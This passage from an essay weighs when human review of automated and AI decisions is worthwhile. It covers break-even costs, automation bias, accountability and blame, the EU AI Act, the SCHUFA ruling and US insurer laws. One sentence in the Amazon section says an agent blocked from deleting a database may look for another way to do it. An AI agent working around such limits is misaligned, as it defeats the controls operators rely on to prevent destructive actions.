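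| Unflagged decisions | About 1 in 2 million | $0.04 | $0.75 | −$0.71 |

Reviewing the flagged decisions would be worthwhile even if reviewers caught only one error in 100, or if they wrongly overturned 1% of the good decisions in the queue. People who argue about whether human review is worthwhile may therefore disagree only because they have different cases in mind.

The test uses an average failure rate, which is misleading when errors come from a shared fault. On a day when a fault causes errors in 1% of decisions, reviewing a random case is worth $700, but nobody knows in advance which day that will be. H is small if a refund repairs most of the damage from an error and large if the damage is permanent.

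The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose f has been halved, so that review gains society 20 cents a case, but the company that runs the system bears only a tenth of the harm from errors and wrongful reversals. The company would lose about 20 cents on each review, so it would have a financial reason to stop reviewing even though review benefits society overall. This is one argument for a legal duty to review.

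### What people contribute

A person may notice errors that a detector misses because its developers did not anticipate them. In Michigan, staff told the unemployment agency's director that the software was finding fraud too often. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but a weaker one for having them approve every case. Reviewers miss a large share of rare errors, and someone who sees one instance of a new fault may take it for an isolated mistake. A few investigators with time to read complaints, compare odd cases and question the rules would probably notice more than a thousand reviewers with 30 seconds per case.

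Another argument for human review is that someone must answer for each decision. Naito uses this argument against the idea that one AI system can check another. If the person legally responsible for a decision approves it because an unchecked AI reviewer passed it, they have certified something that no person reviewed.

But the person who answers for a decision doesn't have to approve it. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and engineer at Amazon Security, argued this in a 2026 interview with The Register. According to The Next Web's report, he said people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

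Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was acting for. When an agent's script takes a service down, whoever deployed the agent is responsible, even if nobody approved the script. Amazon also blocks certain destructive actions and limits each agent's permissions. These limits matter because an agent that cannot delete a database may look for another way to do it. Brandwine said agents behave much better when the instructions explain why an action is forbidden.

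Brandwine was describing his experience, and the article gives no measured catch rates. After a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes to its software, Amazon itself required more reviews by senior engineers, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The two policies are compatible, because a senior engineer who examines a few risky changes has a very different job from someone who clicks "approve" all day. Holding the deployer responsible may encourage care, but it can't undo harm.

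People may also deserve a human hearing whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. Someone accused of fraud, as in Michigan, may want to speak to a person who can listen to circumstances the form had no space for, reconsider the decision, and give reasons.

But a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a file doesn't give anyone a hearing. This argument supports a right to be heard before a serious adverse decision takes effect, and it has little bearing on approvals. It also supports more than a right to appeal afterwards, since many of the people Michigan accused learned of the finding too late to appeal. Waiting for a hearing before taking anyone's wages would have protected people who missed the deadline.

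Finally, reviewers' corrections can help developers improve the system, although auditing a random sample can supply much of the same information more cheaply. At 25 cents a case, checking 10,000 decisions a day costs $2,500, while checking all 100 million costs $25 million. Approvals are less useful than corrections as training data. If reviewers tend to accept the machine's answer, treating every approval as proof that the answer was right will train the next version to repeat the same mistakes.

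### Cost, delay and growing queues

The simplest argument against review is that people are slow and expensive. Sending them only the riskiest cases removes most of the cost, as the break-even table shows, but some work remains even if the machine becomes more accurate. Naito divides that work into three parts: identifying what kind of statement the machine has made, judging whether it is sound, and acting on the result. Someone reading a thermometer already knows that the number is a temperature, but someone reading AI-written text must first decide whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, because each needs a different check.

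Naito expects greater accuracy to reduce only the work of judging outputs, and partly for the bad reason that people check less carefully when errors are rare. If a more accurate system also produces more outputs that are acceptable, people have more to act on.

Hiring reviewers may not keep up with submissions if anyone can submit work and AI makes it easy to produce. Naito proposes limiting how much reaches reviewers, based on features that software can count. A patent application with 50 claims and a 120-page specification would use more of the limit than one with three claims and ten pages. Applications beyond the limit could still get in after a wait. One large preprint server has adopted a simpler limit of two papers a month per person.

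In Naito's simulations, reviewers were overwhelmed a median of three years later with this design than with hiring and training alone. The ranges of growth and cost were assumptions, and in most simulations the design had no advantage if its effect on the workload faded within about six years. Limits can also be unfair to people who have a good reason to submit a lot of work, or who cannot wait. They would make little sense for medical scans, where the number of patients determines the workload and a hospital can plan its staffing around it.

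Naito also considers the objection that superficial review is acceptable if the machine makes fewer errors than people. Naito replies that when errors are severe, the total number matters, and it rises if volume grows faster than the failure rate falls. That is a good reason to track the total, but it doesn't show that human review reduces it.

### When the machine is better than its reviewers

Reviewers can make a good system worse by overturning good decisions. In the break-even example, reviewers check every decision. Each day they correct 700 harmful errors and wrongly overturn about 100,000 good decisions, or 143 for each error they correct. Review comes close to breaking even only because a harmful error does 200 times as much damage as a wrongful reversal.

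The wrongful reversals may also affect some groups more than others. Alex Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a computer's recommendation of lenient bail terms for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. This difference would not show up in an average value for f.

The best-known evidence on how well people and AI perform together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

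Teams of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse. Teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as a piece of text.

A machine that makes one harmful error in 100,000 decisions will usually be more accurate than its reviewers, so the meta-analysis suggests that reviewers will reduce its average accuracy. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Reviewers who prevent one death and cause ten short delays lower the system's accuracy but probably do more good than harm. The experiments in the meta-analysis also used older AI systems that made frequent errors, so they provide little direct evidence about reviewing systems that rarely fail.

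In a trial published in the same month, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose, with or without access to GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't use it. Access to GPT-4 presumably helped so little because the physicians did not know when to trust it or how best to question it.

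Later evidence from breast screening is more favourable to combining people and AI. In the MASAI trial, radiologists used AI that also selected which images needed a second reader. They caught a larger share of cancers than ordinary double reading by two radiologists did, without more false alarms. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the software.

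Much of the difference may come from how people and machines divide the work. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the software's result can contribute independent evidence. A reviewer who sees only a finished answer and an "approve" button has less to contribute, and can easily accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

### False reassurance

Ineffective review can do harm even if it never changes a decision, because it makes people feel safe about using a bad system. This is the main objection to human oversight policies in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 of them. Green argues that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security that allows governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

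Green has made a similar point about Google's bans of Gmail accounts, saying that the overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that policymakers in the United States are quickly adopting a human in the loop as the default answer for AI in government.

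The best reply is that poor review can be improved, and that removing it could leave affected people with no protection. An agency can reduce its reviewers' workload, measure their catch rate with seeded errors and publish the results. Green does not propose letting the software decide alone either. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get to examine and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

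Green's proposal would make the agency prove its case before anyone is harmed. Officials planning Robodebt would have had to defend income averaging itself, not just promise that staff would check the debts. The proposal would be harder to apply to a chat assistant that changes every few weeks, and a public vote does not guarantee that voters or officials understand the evidence. But it is reasonable to expect an organisation that relies on reviewers to make a system safe to have evidence that they catch its errors.

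### Blame without control

A nominal reviewer can also protect the organisation from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. IBM has described reliance on a human in the loop as "liability laundering", according to The Next Web.

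A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can fall on an operator. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators identified her distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

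The driver could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car, leaving her alone to keep a long, uneventful watch, which people are known to do badly. Blaming only her would leave Uber's decisions unexamined.

Removing all personal responsibility could make reviewers careless. In experiments published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A fair arrangement would hold reviewers responsible for what they could reasonably have caught, and managers responsible for the workload, the tools and reviewers' authority to say no. For example, a reviewer who gets 30 seconds to check an hour's worth of evidence should not be blamed for missing a detail.

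### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

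The strictest provision concerns software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt if this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. Those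 bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The word "effectively" suggests that a person with no real ability to intervene would not satisfy Article 14. The article also requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks, but it sets no minimum catch rate, workload limit or test for reviewers. EU payment law is much more specific and sets maximum fraud rates for firms that want to skip identity checks.

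Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires developers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to prevent it. Awareness may achieve little, since the people who checked an AI agent's code missed most of the hidden defects despite a warning about the test's limits.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the law puts this duty on the wrong organisation, or at least on too few. The developer must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work. That organisation must assign overseers with the necessary skills and competence, but the duty concerning automation bias does not apply to it. For example, a hospital could buy well-designed software and then give its staff too little time to question the results.

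Enforcement will also be difficult. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a machine, an investigator usually has to know the right answer, and for many decisions nobody does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also describes the lack of clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. The standards could also require tests with seeded errors, where the investigator already knows the right answer.

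### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

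The rule seems easy to avoid because it covers only "solely" automated processing. A company could have an employee approve each decision and argue that the rule no longer applied. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a related argument in court. It calculates scores that banks use when deciding whether to lend. A woman whom the court called OQ had been refused a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

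The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

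The ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid the law by adding a person whose decision nearly always follows the score. But it doesn't specify how often a lender must depart from the score, and the rate of agreement is an unreliable test of whether someone is really reviewing the decisions. If a system makes one error in 100,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99,999 times, only one fewer than a reviewer who approved everything without looking. A regulator would need evidence of what the reviewers examined, whether they had the authority to disagree, and what they did when the system was wrong.

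The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a separate package of amendments to digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken the existing prohibition. A draft compromise between the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

### US laws on insurers' medical decisions

Several US states have adopted rules for insurers' automated refusals to pay for medical care. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum helped draw attention to the problem by reporting that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software had flagged claims whose treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

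A doctor had approved every one of those refusals, so a law that only required a person's approval would have changed nothing. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, goes somewhat further. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues, and not AI, may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Any AI tool the insurer uses must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and cannot rely only on group data.

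Arizona's 2025 law addresses superficial approval more directly. It requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. A medical director who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim would struggle to show that they had reviewed it individually and used independent judgment.

These laws focus on denials and let insurers approve claims automatically. This makes sense under the break-even test, because a wrongful denial can harm a patient's health, while a wrongful approval usually costs the insurer money. The laws also give insurers a reason to approve doubtful claims when a review would cost more than the treatment.

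Neither state sets a minimum review time or catch rate. A minimum time would be easy to enforce but could be wasteful, since some denials are obvious and others take an hour to judge. Regulators could instead test reviewers on a mix of correct denials and past denials that an independent panel had found wrong, and measure how many of each they overturned. That would provide estimates of both d and f.
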